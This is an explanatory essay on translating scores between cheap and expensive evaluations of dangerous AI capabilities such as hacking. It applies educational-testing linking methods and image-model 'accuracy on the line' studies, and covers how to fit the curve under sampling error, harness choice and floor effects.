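# Converting scores between two evaluations of the same AI capability

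## Two evaluations of one capability, and what it means to translate between them

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm through misuse or loss of control. Examples include attacking computer networks and helping to make a biological weapon. Each capability usually has more than one test, and some tests take far more time and effort than others. For hacking, one quick test is a multiple-choice quiz of 200 questions on computer security, with four options each, which a model finishes in minutes. A much longer test is a simulated attack, in which the tester sets up a practice network of a dozen machines, gives the model a command line on the first, and lets it spend hours trying to reach a file on the last.

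Suppose a model answers 164 of the 200 quiz questions correctly (82%) and, on the network, completes an average of 6 of the 20 steps that lead to the file (30%). On a plot with quiz scores on the horizontal axis and network scores on the vertical axis, these paired scores make one point, at (82, 30). Every other model that takes both tests adds another point. If the points lie close to a simple curve, the curve can be used to estimate a new model's network score from its quiz score alone. Such a curve, together with its range of error, is a translation from the quiz to the network.

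### What goes into a score

The point at 82 and 30 depends on the evaluations as well as the model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that invited proposals for research on AI testing in early 2025, used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the conditions, grading and reporting. In that sense, an evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of running a model on them, and a scoring rule. The score is the resulting number. Changing any of these parts can move the point on the plot, even if the model stays the same.

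The simulated attack is an agentic evaluation, meaning that the model uses tools over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. The model runs in a harness, which consists of the software, tools and prompts it uses and the limits placed on it. A harness that stops the model after 50 commands may well produce a lower score than one that allows 5,000. Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for instance by rewriting the prompt, adding tools or training the model a little on similar tasks. If testers put little effort into elicitation, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

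Score format, meaning how a model gives its answers and how the tester marks them, matters too. The format may be multiple choice, an exact match with a stored answer, or grading by another model. Blind guessing earns roughly nothing on the network but 25% on a quiz with four options, so an 82% on the quiz is about three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

### What a translation is good for

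A major reason to translate between the two evaluations is that the quiz is easier to run. A developer could run it on every intermediate version of a model and use the practice network only when the quiz score gives a reason to. Schools do something similar. *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a US National Research Council study of links between American school tests, describes short forms of a test that are used for screening and whose scores testers have linked to the scale of the long form.

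An older version of this idea uses a trigger score instead of a curve. A developer picks an easier evaluation and sets a trigger score on it, low enough that any model will reach the trigger before it reaches the dangerous level on the real evaluation. This is called a yellow-line evaluation, and the developer can skip the more expensive real evaluation until a model reaches the trigger. If the easier evaluation is the real one with easier tasks, its design almost guarantees that the scheme is safe, since a model that can break into a well-defended network can presumably break into the same network with half the defences switched off. A separate test, such as the quiz, doesn't provide that guarantee. The less predictable the relation between the two evaluations, the lower the developer has to set the trigger. A low trigger causes false alarms, and each one requires running the real evaluation.

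As models approach the threshold, the developer must either have the expensive evaluation ready to run or be willing to pause until it is. The cheap test also needs a separate margin for weak elicitation, because the gap between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and hard to predict.

Translation would also help outsiders compare developers who report different tests. If one company publishes a quiz score and its rival publishes a network score, nobody can rank the two models on hacking without converting one score into the other. California once considered a similar scheme for its schools, in which districts would have chosen from a list of commercial tests and testers would have linked the tests so that the state could rate every school. According to the National Research Council, many experts thought the tests could not be linked satisfactorily, partly because they differed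 too much in content and format. Many people also feared that districts would pick whichever test best fitted their own curriculum, since high scores could earn schools money. The state dropped the plan and chose a single test. An AI developer that can choose which benchmark to publish has a similar incentive to pick the one that best suits its model.

The last use is continuing a record of progress when a new evaluation replaces an old one. An evaluation reaches its ceiling when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. This can happen fast. Open Philanthropy noted in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best earlier AI score was 56% and human experts averaged 69.7%. Connecting the old and new scores requires running both evaluations on the same models while both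 can still distinguish between them. Publishers of school tests do this routinely when they release a new edition.

### The project as an open problem

In March 2025, Marius Hobbhahn and more than 20 contributors proposed translation as a research project in *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, under the heading "Predictability from fast-and-simple to hard-and-rigorous benchmarks". The aim is to have cheap evaluations that developers can run often and use to decide when to run expensive ones. For example, a question-and-answer benchmark on biological risk would help them decide whether more extensive agentic tests are worth running. The proposed method is to take existing cheap benchmarks that seem likely to predict a demanding evaluation and check whether they do.

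The list gives three transfers of most interest. The first is from question-answering to agents, as with the quiz and the network. The second is from automated evaluations to evaluations that need people to run them. The third is from either kind of automated test to an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. Each moves closer to the conditions of real harm, which would involve long chains of action and usually human beings. Each also makes points on the plot harder to collect. A tester can put fifty models through a quiz in a short time, but an uplift trial needs a fresh group of participants for every model, so the third transfer may have to be estimated from very few points.

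Hobbhahn and the contributors rate the project as simple to medium in difficulty and allow one to four weeks for it. That seems plausible for the pairs they suggest, which are benchmarks that already exist:

- the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and far harder ones;
- HumanEval, where a model writes short functions, with SWE-bench, where it repairs faults in real software projects;
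- any general cybersecurity benchmark with Cybench, a set of multi-step hacking puzzles.

It seems optimistic for uplift trials. The two mathematics sets differ mainly in difficulty, while HumanEval and SWE-bench also differ in what the model has to do. A good fit on the mathematics pair would therefore be only weak evidence that quiz scores can be converted into scores on agent tasks.

Open Philanthropy asked for much the same research and added a purpose that the list does not mention under this heading. Even when nobody needs a forecast, cheap evaluations could help testers notice surprising results that deserve a closer look, such as a model that scores far from the curve.

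### Equating, concordance and prediction

How far a translation can be trusted depends on the kind of link the two tests support. In *Linking and Equating*, Holland and Dorans (2006) organised the types of link used in educational testing into a framework. Moses (2025) still uses it in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, in the current edition of the field's standard handbook. Three types matter here, each supporting a weaker claim than the one before.

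Equating produces interchangeable scores. *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores* (Dorans, 1999) compares it to converting the length of a piece of string from inches to centimetres and back. Tests come near this only under strict conditions. The National Research Council reserves the term "equating" for forms of a single test that share a blueprint, have about the same difficulty and reliability, run under the same standardised conditions and serve the same purpose. It should then make no difference to test-takers which form they sit. Reliability matters because a weak candidate who could choose between two forms should take the less reliable one, which offers a better chance of a fluke.

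Different editions of the SAT, an American college admission test, meet these conditions well enough, but the SAT and its rival, the ACT, do not. In the versions that Dorans compared, the ACT had sections on English usage and science reasoning, and the SAT had neither. The two tests are instead linked by a concordance, which pairs scores that hold the same rank in a stated population. To make one, testers take a group of people who sat both tests and pair the scores that the same share of the group fell below. ACT (2018), the organisation behind the ACT, reported that the table it produced with the College Board, which owns the SAT, uses data from nearly 600,000 students who graduated from high school in 2017. The table, reprinted in the Louisiana Board of Regents' *ACT SAT Concordance 2018* (2018), pairs an ACT composite of 28 with an SAT total of 1300 to 1320.

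The table can be read in both directions, but its paired scores probably tell applicants less than most assume. The College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* describes them as having the same rank within a group who take both tests at about the same time, and cautions that they do not perfectly predict a student's score on the other test. The pairings also depend on the group. Moses reports that an ACT–SAT concordance differed between women and men and among racial and ethnic groups, largely because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT sum and 50% of the SAT total. A concordance can also go out of date when the tests change. The 2018 table was the first since the SAT's redesign in 2016, and ACT expects a new study in 2027.

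Prediction is the most modest of the three. It forecasts one score from the other as accurately as possible, with a margin of error, and the two tests need not measure the same thing. The classic case, according to Dorans, is forecasting students' grade averages from their earlier grades and school test scores.

### Why prediction runs in one direction only

A concordance uses one table for both directions, but prediction needs a separate table for each. To see why, suppose forty models have taken the security quiz and the network attack. Their quiz scores average 60 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 15, and their network scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between the two is 0.8, where 1 would mean all the points lie on a rising straight line.

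A new model scores 90 on the quiz, two standard deviations above the average. A concordance matches scores by rank, so if both sets of scores have the same shape, it pairs the 90 with the network score two standard deviations above the average, which is 70. The best forecast is lower, because some of the 90 probably comes from things that do not help on a network, such as lucky guesses or a good memory for textbook definitions. Linear regression, the standard method, allows for this by multiplying the model's distance above the average by the correlation. That gives 1.6 standard deviations, or a network score of 62.

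Forecasting back from a network score of 62 gives a quiz score of 79, not the original 90. Among models that score 62 on the network, the best forecast of the quiz score is 1.6 times 0.8, or 1.28, standard deviations above the average. The two directions disagree because they average over different models. Forecasting the network from the quiz averages the points in a narrow vertical strip of the plot, above a quiz score of 90, while forecasting the quiz from the network averages a horizontal strip, at a network score of 62. The forecasts agree in both directions only when the correlation is perfect. The National Research Council points out that, as a side effect, predicted scores bunch together more than real ones do. Here they would have a standard deviation of 16 instead of 20.

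With AI models, there is often a simpler obstacle to converting network scores back into quiz scores. Many weaker models score zero on a hard agentic evaluation, and a model that scores zero on the network could have any of a wide range of quiz scores.

Dorans used the correlation, r, to measure how much a prediction is worth. The share of uncertainty that it removes is 1 − √(1 − r²), where uncertainty means the standard deviation of the error and the starting point is a person who knows only the average. ACT and SAT totals correlated at 0.92, which removes about 60%. Dorans suggested that a reduction of less than half, meaning a correlation below 0.866, may be a sign that two tests are too far apart for a concordance, and admitted that any cut-off is arbitrary. Moses gives the matching formula for people who use a concordance as though it were a forecast, 1 − √(2(1 − r)). Worked out for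 a few correlations, the two formulas give:

| Correlation | Uncertainty removed by a prediction | Uncertainty removed by a concordance used as a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 40% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 55% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 68% |

At high correlations the choice hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.5, forecasting with a concordance is no more accurate than predicting the average score every time, though you couldn't tell this from the concordance table. The invented pair, with a correlation of 0.8, falls short of Dorans's cut-off. Its forecasts would typically miss by 12 points on the network, so the 62 is better understood as "somewhere between 40 and 85".

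Virginia created a link of about this strength when it changed its school test in 1997. The old and new tests correlated at 0.81 in a sample of 596 eighth-grade mathematics students. The National Research Council reports that the link then predicted results well for the state as a whole, with substantial variation from district to district. Averaging over many test-takers reduces the error, but a developer deciding about one particular model can't average in this way.

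### What pairs of AI evaluations can support

Almost no pairs of AI evaluations can be equated. Two random halves of one question bank, run in the same harness, might be an exception. A quiz and a network attack differ in blueprint, difficulty, reliability and conditions, and the difference in format alone may be enough to rule out equating. The National Research Council found that moving a test from paper to computer had so far changed results little, while hands-on tasks and computer simulations of those tasks gave very different results. Moving from answering questions about an attack to carrying one out looks more like the second case.

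Concordance is possible for some pairs of evaluations, such as two security question sets with similar content and highly correlated scores, but there are few AI models to rank. The ACT and the College Board could draw on hundreds of thousands of students at the same stage of school. An AI tester might have forty models, in which case one model more or less shifts a percentile rank by 2.5 percentage points. It is also hard to say what group the ranking describes, because the forty may span several years and include many closely related models from the same few companies.

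Prediction is therefore the only option for most pairs of evaluations, and certainly for any pair that ends in an uplift trial. Dorans likewise judged that prediction from test scores is the best anyone can expect for school grades, which build up over years under all sorts of conditions. Prediction requires only a sample that took both tests. But Moses notes that it works best for test-takers who resemble that sample, and becomes unstable for dissimilar or later groups. Developers most want forecasts for their newest and strongest model, which is also the one least like the models that supplied the data.

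## Why paired scores can fall on a simple curve

A developer has to extend the curve beyond its last point to forecast the network score of a model stronger than any tested so far. How to extend it depends on why the points lie on a curve. The simplest explanation is that a single skill determines both scores. This explanation, plus one assumption about how hard the test items are, gives an exact formula for the curve.

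### One skill behind both scores

Suppose every item in a test has a difficulty and every model has a skill, and both are numbers on the same scale. A model passes every item whose difficulty is below its skill and fails the rest. Suppose also that the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average m and standard deviation s. A model with skill t then scores the share of the bell curve that lies below t:

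score = Φ((t − m)/s)

The function Φ takes a distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, and returns the share of the bell curve below that point. A model whose skill equals the average difficulty scores Φ(0), or 50%. A model one standard deviation above the average scores Φ(1), or 84%, and a model two standard deviations above scores Φ(2), or 98%.

The probit is the same function run backwards, so it turns a score of 84% into 1 and a score of 50% into 0. It stretches the percentages near 0 and 100, where even a large gain in skill barely moves the score. The probits of a model's scores on two tests are

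z₁ = (t − m₁)/s₁ and z₂ = (t − m₂)/s₂

The first equation gives t = m₁ + s₁z₁. Putting that into the second removes the skill, which nobody can observe, and leaves a relation between the two scores:

z₂ = (s₁/s₂) × z₁ + (m₁ − m₂)/s₂

This is a straight line with slope s₁/s₂ and intercept (m₁ − m₂)/s₂. For example, suppose the first test is a security quiz with typed answers, so that guessing earns no points, and its question difficulties have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second is a set of hacking puzzles whose difficulties have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The slope is then 2 and the intercept is −2.

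| Skill | Quiz score | Puzzle score | Quiz probit | Puzzle probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 16% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 84% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 2 | 2 |

The intercept is the puzzle probit of a model that gets half the quiz questions right. Here it is −2, or a puzzle score of 2%, because the average puzzle is much harder than the average quiz question. The slope depends on how widely difficulty varies within each test. The puzzle difficulties cover half the range of the quiz difficulties, so a given gain in skill raises the puzzle probit twice as much as the quiz probit.

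The choice of scale greatly affects forecasts. Suppose a tester has seen only the two weakest models and draws a straight line through their percentages. For a model that scores 93% on the quiz, the tester would predict a puzzle score of 33%, but the real score would be 84%.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) contains a slightly more realistic version of this derivation, in which a model's probability of passing an item rises with the gap between skill and difficulty. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and 84% when difficulty is one unit below skill. The relation is still a straight line, but the slope becomes √(s₁² + 1)/√(s₂² + 1) and the intercept becomes (m₁ − m₂)/√(s₂² + 1). For the quiz and the puzzles, the slope drops from 2 to 1.26 and the intercept moves from −2 to −0.89. Luck on individual items moves the slope towards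 1, so a slope near 1 doesn't prove that two tests have the same spread of difficulty.

Most of the assumptions only simplify the algebra. If the difficulties in both tests followed another distribution, another transformation would straighten the curve. For the logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve, that transformation is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. If the two tests had differently shaped distributions, the points would still lie on one rising curve, because each level of skill fixes one score on each test.

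The key assumption is that one skill determines the scores on both tests. Suppose the network attack also takes persistence, which the quiz doesn't measure. Two models with equal quiz scores could then have very different network scores. The points would scatter, and no rescaling of the axes would put them on a line.

### Rebuilt tests for images and text

Recht and colleagues proposed the derivation to explain a surprising result. They wanted to know whether years of competition on two image-recognition tests, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, had produced models that merely suited those test images. They built new test sets by following the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr that were uploaded around the same time as the originals, and paid crowdworkers to check that each one matched its label.

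Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models barely changed and the paired scores lay close to a straight line. Each percentage point gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. If the newer models had merely adapted to the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones.

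On the probit scale, these extra gains mostly disappear. Among the eight ImageNet models in the main results, the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and the worst from 35.1% to 24.1%. A probit line through just those two has a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of −0.33, and predicts the new scores of the other six to within one point. The published straight line in percentages predicts 18.8% for the worst model, five points too low. The same calculation on CIFAR-10 gives a slope of 1.00. In terms of the derivation, the new images are about as varied in difficulty as the old ones, but harder on average. The best models seemed to gain more on the new images because their old scores were already close to 100%.

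Recht and colleagues also varied the difficulty directly. They recorded how many crowdworkers had picked each photograph as an example of its category, and built two more test sets from photographs with higher agreement. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second, and 2.1 points higher for the third. All three sets gave a good linear fit, as expected if only the average difficulty had changed. But the researchers warned against taking their derivation as "the true explanation".

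A similar pattern holds for text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, worked with SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. They collected new questions on passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon product reviews, and ran more than 100 existing systems on all four sets. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that a straight line accounts for, was 0.99 for Wikipedia, 0.97 for the *Times*, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon. Plotting the scores on probit axes raised the Amazon figure to 0.94, even though the scores included partial credit for overlapping words and so were not simple pass rates.

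The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves. They scored 95.1 on the original test, level with the best system, but 92.1 on the Amazon reviews, where that system scored 81.7. A curve fitted to the systems' scores would have underestimated the human score on the reviews by about ten points, so the curve depends on who takes the tests as well as on the two tests.

### How far the pattern extends

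Rebuilt tests are about as close to their originals as two tests can be. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wider range of test pairs, using more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They trained each model on one source of images, tested it on fresh images from that source and on images from elsewhere, and plotted both scores on probit axes. The R² was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt version (219 models) and 0.984 for satellite photographs taken in different years (162 models).

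Training a model for longer, on more data or with different settings moved it along the line. If language models behaved the same way, a developer could place an unfinished model on the same curve as the finished one.

The comparison of axes gave an R² of 0.98 for plain percentages on the ImageNet pair, and 1.0 after rounding for both probit and logit. This difference matters because it can reflect much larger errors for some models. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted 66 ImageNet models both ways. The largest residual (the gap between a model's actual score and the line's prediction) was 4.4 percentage points on plain axes and 1.0 on probit axes. Choosing between probit and logit makes little difference by comparison.

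Some pairs gave no usable line. In one pair, both evaluations tested tumour detection in small patches of tissue, the first with tissue from hospitals in the models' training data and the second with tissue from a new hospital. Models that scored 95% on the first scored anywhere from 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the second.

One possible cause is that the new hospital's 85,054 patches came from only ten slides, so the test contained far fewer independent items than it seemed. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this on a simpler task by filling 10,000-picture tests with altered copies of a smaller number of originals. The fit was very poor with one or two originals per category and much better with 100 or more. The same problem could affect agentic evaluations, where a few long tasks may supply most of the score.

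A model can also depart from a line that fits the other models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) took image models already trained on a large, varied dataset and trained them further on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Partway through this further training, the models scored higher on the rebuilt tests than the line predicted, but by the end they had dropped back to it. When their advantage was near its peak, they correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

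That result doesn't fit a single skill, because a model of middling skill shouldn't pass items that stronger models fail. It also means scores from an unfinished version of a model can be misleading, at least when that version started from broader training than the models used to fit the curve.

### Good fits without the one-skill explanation

Mania and Sra derive a nearly straight line between paired scores without assuming bell curves. They assume that a stronger model passes nearly every item a weaker one passes, and that when items are grouped by which models pass them, each group makes up a similar share of both tests.

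Three models might score 60%, 70% and 80% on the first test, with each one passing every item that the weaker ones pass. The items that the middle model passes and the weakest fails then make up 10% of the test, and so do the items that the strongest passes and the middle one fails. If both groups grow or shrink by the same factor on the second test, the middle model's score stays exactly halfway between the other two. If each group can change by at most a fifth, the worst case is 12% and 8%, which puts the middle model 2 points from halfway. The three pairs of scores therefore lie close to a straight line whatever the distribution of difficulty.

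Neither condition is enough alone. If the slices changed to 40% and zero, the scores could become 50%, 90% and 90%, putting the middle model 20 points above the halfway point between the other two. If the three models made their mistakes independently, their scores on the second test could be 65%, 57% and 83%, even if the slices changed no more than the real ones did between the two ImageNet tests.

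The ImageNet models come fairly close to meeting both conditions. In every pair of the 66 models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, and in about three quarters of the pairs, the figure was below 5%. Mania and Sra also found that a line with one bend fitted the plain percentages almost as well as the probit line did (R² of 0.997 against 0.998). The probit fit is therefore weak evidence that difficulties follow a bell curve.

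A simple curve doesn't prove that both evaluations measure a single skill. The first condition requires only that the models rank in nearly the same order on every item, whatever the cause of that ranking. Suppose knowledge of security and persistence on long tasks are separate skills, and every new generation of models improves at both. The quiz and network scores would still fall on an equally neat line. If a developer then trained a model on security textbooks alone, its quiz score would rise but its network score would stay the same. Distinguishing a shared skill from two skills that rise together takes further tests, which are described later, along with the evidence from language models.

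### Curves that probit axes do not straighten

Guessing is the easiest of these problems to fix. On a quiz with four options, a model that knows the answers to a share p of the questions and guesses the rest scores about 0.25 + 0.75p. If the same questions are given in a typed-answer version and a four-option version, models that score 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% on the typed version would score about 27%, 37%, 63%, 88% and 98% on the multiple-choice one. On the probit scale, each step between these models adds about 1 to the typed score but only 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 to the multiple-choice score, so a plot of multiple-choice scores against typed scores bends sharply near the 25% guessing floor.

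Subtracting 0.25 from each score and dividing by 0.75 restores the straight line, but it can't recover the information lost to guessing. On 200 questions, a model that guesses blindly will typically score about three percentage points above or below 25%. Its corrected score is therefore negative about half the time, and a negative score has no probit.

Random failures cause a related distortion. In the 2021 image study, Miller and colleagues point out that a model that answers some questions normally and guesses at random on the rest moves along a straight line in percentages, and so moves off a probit line. Something similar would happen to a model that refuses dangerous requests. If the model that scores 84% on the quiz and 50% on the puzzles refused half the items on each at random, its scores would drop to 42% and 25%. The curve predicts a puzzle score of less than 1% for a quiz score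 of 42%, so the model would seem far better at puzzles than its quiz score predicts, though its skill hadn't changed.

Tasks with many steps bend the curve in another way. If test B requires n steps in a row, and a model passes each one independently with probability A, its chance of finishing is

B = Aⁿ

With 32 steps, the length of one simulated network attack discussed later, small differences in A become large differences in B:

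| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | The same, with one retry per step | Average share of steps finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 27% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 48% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | 73% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | 85% |

When the single-step score rises from 90% to 98%, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 3% to 52%, but a developer watching only the single-step score might think little had changed. Plotting both scores on logarithmic axes makes this curve exactly straight, because log B = n × log A. Probit axes make it only approximately straight. A probit line through the first two rows predicts that B is 58% when A is 98% and 82% when A is 99%, which is 6 and 10 points too high. A developer with only a few noisy scores probably wouldn't notice the bend until the forecast failed.

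The formula is at best a rough guide to real attacks, because steps differ in difficulty and failures tend to occur together. If a model that fails one step would also have failed all the others, B equals A. The harness and the scoring rule matter at least as much. Allowing one retry per step raises the 90% model's chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. The scoring rule for the invented network averages the share of steps finished before the first failure, which removes much of the sudden rise.

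The hardest case to correct is when models learn a misleading shortcut. If most cats in the training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model can do well by recognising the background instead of the animal. This raises its accuracy on typical photographs but lowers it on unusual ones, such as a cat on a lawn.

In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six image collections and compared each model's accuracy on common and rare kinds of picture. Three of the collections contained a shortcut, a feature that usually but not always accompanies the correct label. In those three, the points formed a tight crescent that stayed curved on probit axes, while in the others the relation became straight on probit axes. They then varied the strength of the shortcut with the number of training images fixed at 10,000, and a stronger shortcut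 produced a more curved relation.

A quiz can also offer shortcuts. If the correct option tends to be the longest, for instance, models that learned to pick the longest option would score higher without getting any better at attacking a network. Shortcuts can even reverse the relation between two scores. On part of the crescent, the models that did better on common pictures did worse on rare ones, and Liang and colleagues warn that anyone who assumes a straight trend there may systematically overestimate how well a model will do.

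## Collecting paired scores and fitting the curve

Giving the same models both evaluations is what school testers call a single-group design. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, warns that pupils may do worse on the second test because they are tired, or better because they have had practice, so half of them should take the tests in the opposite order. Models don't have this problem if every run starts fresh. The closest equivalent is a company changing the model behind its online service between the two tests. The tester can avoid this by running both tests on the same dated version of the model.

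### Choosing the models

The models should cover as much of the range of both tests as possible, especially the part where the developer will make decisions. Suppose eight models score 20%, 30% and so on up to 90% on a quiz. If the tester instead used two models at each of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the slope of a line fitted to the logits of their scores would be about twice as uncertain, even with the same scatter around the line.

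A narrow range of scores can also make a weak translation look accurate. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted the scores of 14 models on four agentic benchmarks from 100 short items picked from 19 cheaper benchmarks. For each model, they picked the items and fitted the prediction using the other 13, then compared the prediction with the model's real score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points. It was smallest, at 2.1 points, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real software projects. But that benchmark also had the lowest correlation between predicted and real scores, 0.61, which by Dorans's formula means the predictions removed only about a fifth of the uncertainty. The real scores were probably so close together that guessing the average every time would have done nearly as well.

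Extending the range downwards usually means adding older or smaller models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are useful because companies often withdraw old models from their online services. But old models may differ from new ones in more than strength. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for a model with a very different architecture or training method, and recommend updating the set of models from time to time.

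If the models that took the old test are no longer available, an alternative is a design from school testing in which two different groups each take one of the tests and both answer some shared items. In Kolen's example, the first group averages 72 on the first test and gets 65% of the shared items right, while the second group averages 77 on the second test and gets 75% of the shared items right. The second group did ten points better on the shared items but only five points better on its own test, so the second test is probably harder. Kolen calls this reasoning oversimplified and adds that the shared items must be a miniature version of the whole test. A quiz and a network attack have no items in common that could serve this purpose.

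### Fixing the conditions

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the ranking of the harnesses reversed when the model changed, and that the same model upgrade helped more than twice as much in one harness as in the others. It therefore recommends that an evaluation state which pairing of model and harness it tested.

The easiest way to keep the points comparable is to run every model in the same harness, with the same tools, number of attempts and token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write). Song and colleagues kept the harness constant by taking all their agentic scores from a leaderboard that uses only one. But a common harness may suit some models better than others. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude models did better with one web-browsing harness and OpenAI's models with another. A given model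 also scored consistently lower in general-purpose harnesses than in specialised ones.

A tester could instead use the best harness for each model. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it makes the scores depend on how hard the tester searched for a good harness. Either policy can produce a usable curve, as long as the tester applies the same policy to new models as to the models used to fit the curve.

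The number of attempts per task has a large effect on scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It would score 52.9% if a task counted as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeded, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed. If published scores follow different rules, the differences between rules could easily be larger than the differences between models.

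Differences in token budget are harder to correct for afterwards, because a larger budget doesn't reliably raise the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that when four models were run with more reasoning effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. If the budgets can't be equal, the tester should at least record them, along with the harness version, the prompt, the step limit and how often each model refused.

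### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even under fixed conditions, a score is partly luck. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, the binomial formula gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 82% on a 200-question quiz has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A score of 30% on a 50-task agentic test has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

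The formula gives too small a standard error when items come in groups, as with the tissue patches from ten slides or several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of those questions wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024, not the Miller of the image studies) gives a correction based on how much the scores within each group rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If every group has m items and any two answers in a group have a correlation of ρ, the correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 200 quiz questions came in 40 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 2.7 to 4.7 points.

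Some of this error matters less for converting scores than for a single score. If the 50 tasks happen to be easy, every model scores higher and the whole curve moves up, which isn't a problem as long as the developer keeps using the same tasks. The choice of tasks scatters the points only when particular tasks suit some models more than others. Chance variation between runs always scatters them, because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

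Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs of the same agent. The highest and lowest of an agent's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The standard deviation between runs was about half what a binomial model predicts for one agent (1.0 points against 2.1) and nearly equal to the prediction for another (1.8 against 1.9). Two runs of the same agent usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences grew into different approaches to the task.

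Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, is a poor way to reduce variation in scores between runs. At a temperature of zero, the agents' scores still varied, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, because a model at a different temperature is in effect a different model.

Averaging several runs works better. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation from run-to-run luck by √k, so four runs would cut it from 1.8 points to 0.9. But four attempts at each of 50 tasks are not 200 independent results, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation scores, treats repeated attempts at one task as a group. The number of runs needed depends on the number of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that, on a single coding task, detecting one particular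 model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each model, and telling the harnesses apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each harness.

Repeating the agentic test costs far more than repeating the quiz. At the price Song and colleagues list for science questions, 200 quiz questions cost about two dollars with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts one pass over SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935 for three leading models, so five passes for each of eight models would cost around $32,000. Shi and colleagues propose stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. This cut the steps on SWE-bench Verified by 26% and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average, about as much as chance affects the score from a single run.

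### Why variants of one model are not independent points

The 14 models in the *PACE* study came from eight developers, and 11 shared a developer with at least one other model. When Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the fit still included Claude Opus 4.5. Two versions of a model usually share much of their training data and methods, so if one scores above the curve, the other probably does too. The average error of 3.8 points may therefore be too low for a model from a developer outside the study.

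The correction for grouped questions gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose forty models come from eight families of five, and the residuals of any two models in a family have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the height of the curve, the forty models provide only as much information as 40/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent ones. Running the same model at several reasoning settings, or including unfinished versions of it, adds even less information than including different models from the same family. These variants can still fill gaps in the range, provided the tester treats each family as a unit when calculating the error, for example by resampling whole families.

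### Scores at the floor and ceiling

A model that solves none of the agentic tasks has no finite logit, since log(0) is minus infinity. Dropping such models biases the curve. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of solving none of 100 tasks, and when it does solve at least one, its score averages 1.6%. Dropping the zeros therefore removes the unlucky weak models, which makes the curve too high at the bottom and too flat overall.

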